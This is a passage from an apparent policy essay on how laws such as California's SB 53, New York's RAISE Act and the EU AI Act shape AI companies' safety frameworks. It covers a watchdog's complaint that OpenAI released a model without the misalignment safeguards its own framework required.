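The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate that commitment. SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The timing doesn't show that the law was the reason, and the company gave other reasons. But once breaking a promise carries a legal penalty, a cautious lawyer will want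 to remove the promise before the company might have to break it.

Other jurisdictions are adding similar duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Future of Life Institute's experts also received the relevant provisions of Illinois' SB 315 as a reference for their grading. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The AI Office can then compare a leaked incident with the framework the company submitted, even if the public version contains less.

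A regulator still needs to find out what happened inside the company. For this reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach that would combine disclosure by companies with legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. The report also noted that Illinois and New York were then considering bills to require yearly outside audits. An auditor with access to internal records could compare a company's conduct with its promises, which the people who compile scorecards can't do.

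The first prominent complaint under SB 53 accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

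It is unclear whether the attorney general took up the complaint. Unlike the volunteers who reported Chinese factories, the watchdog had no legal limit to point to. OpenAI had written the rule itself, so it could argue about what the rule meant.
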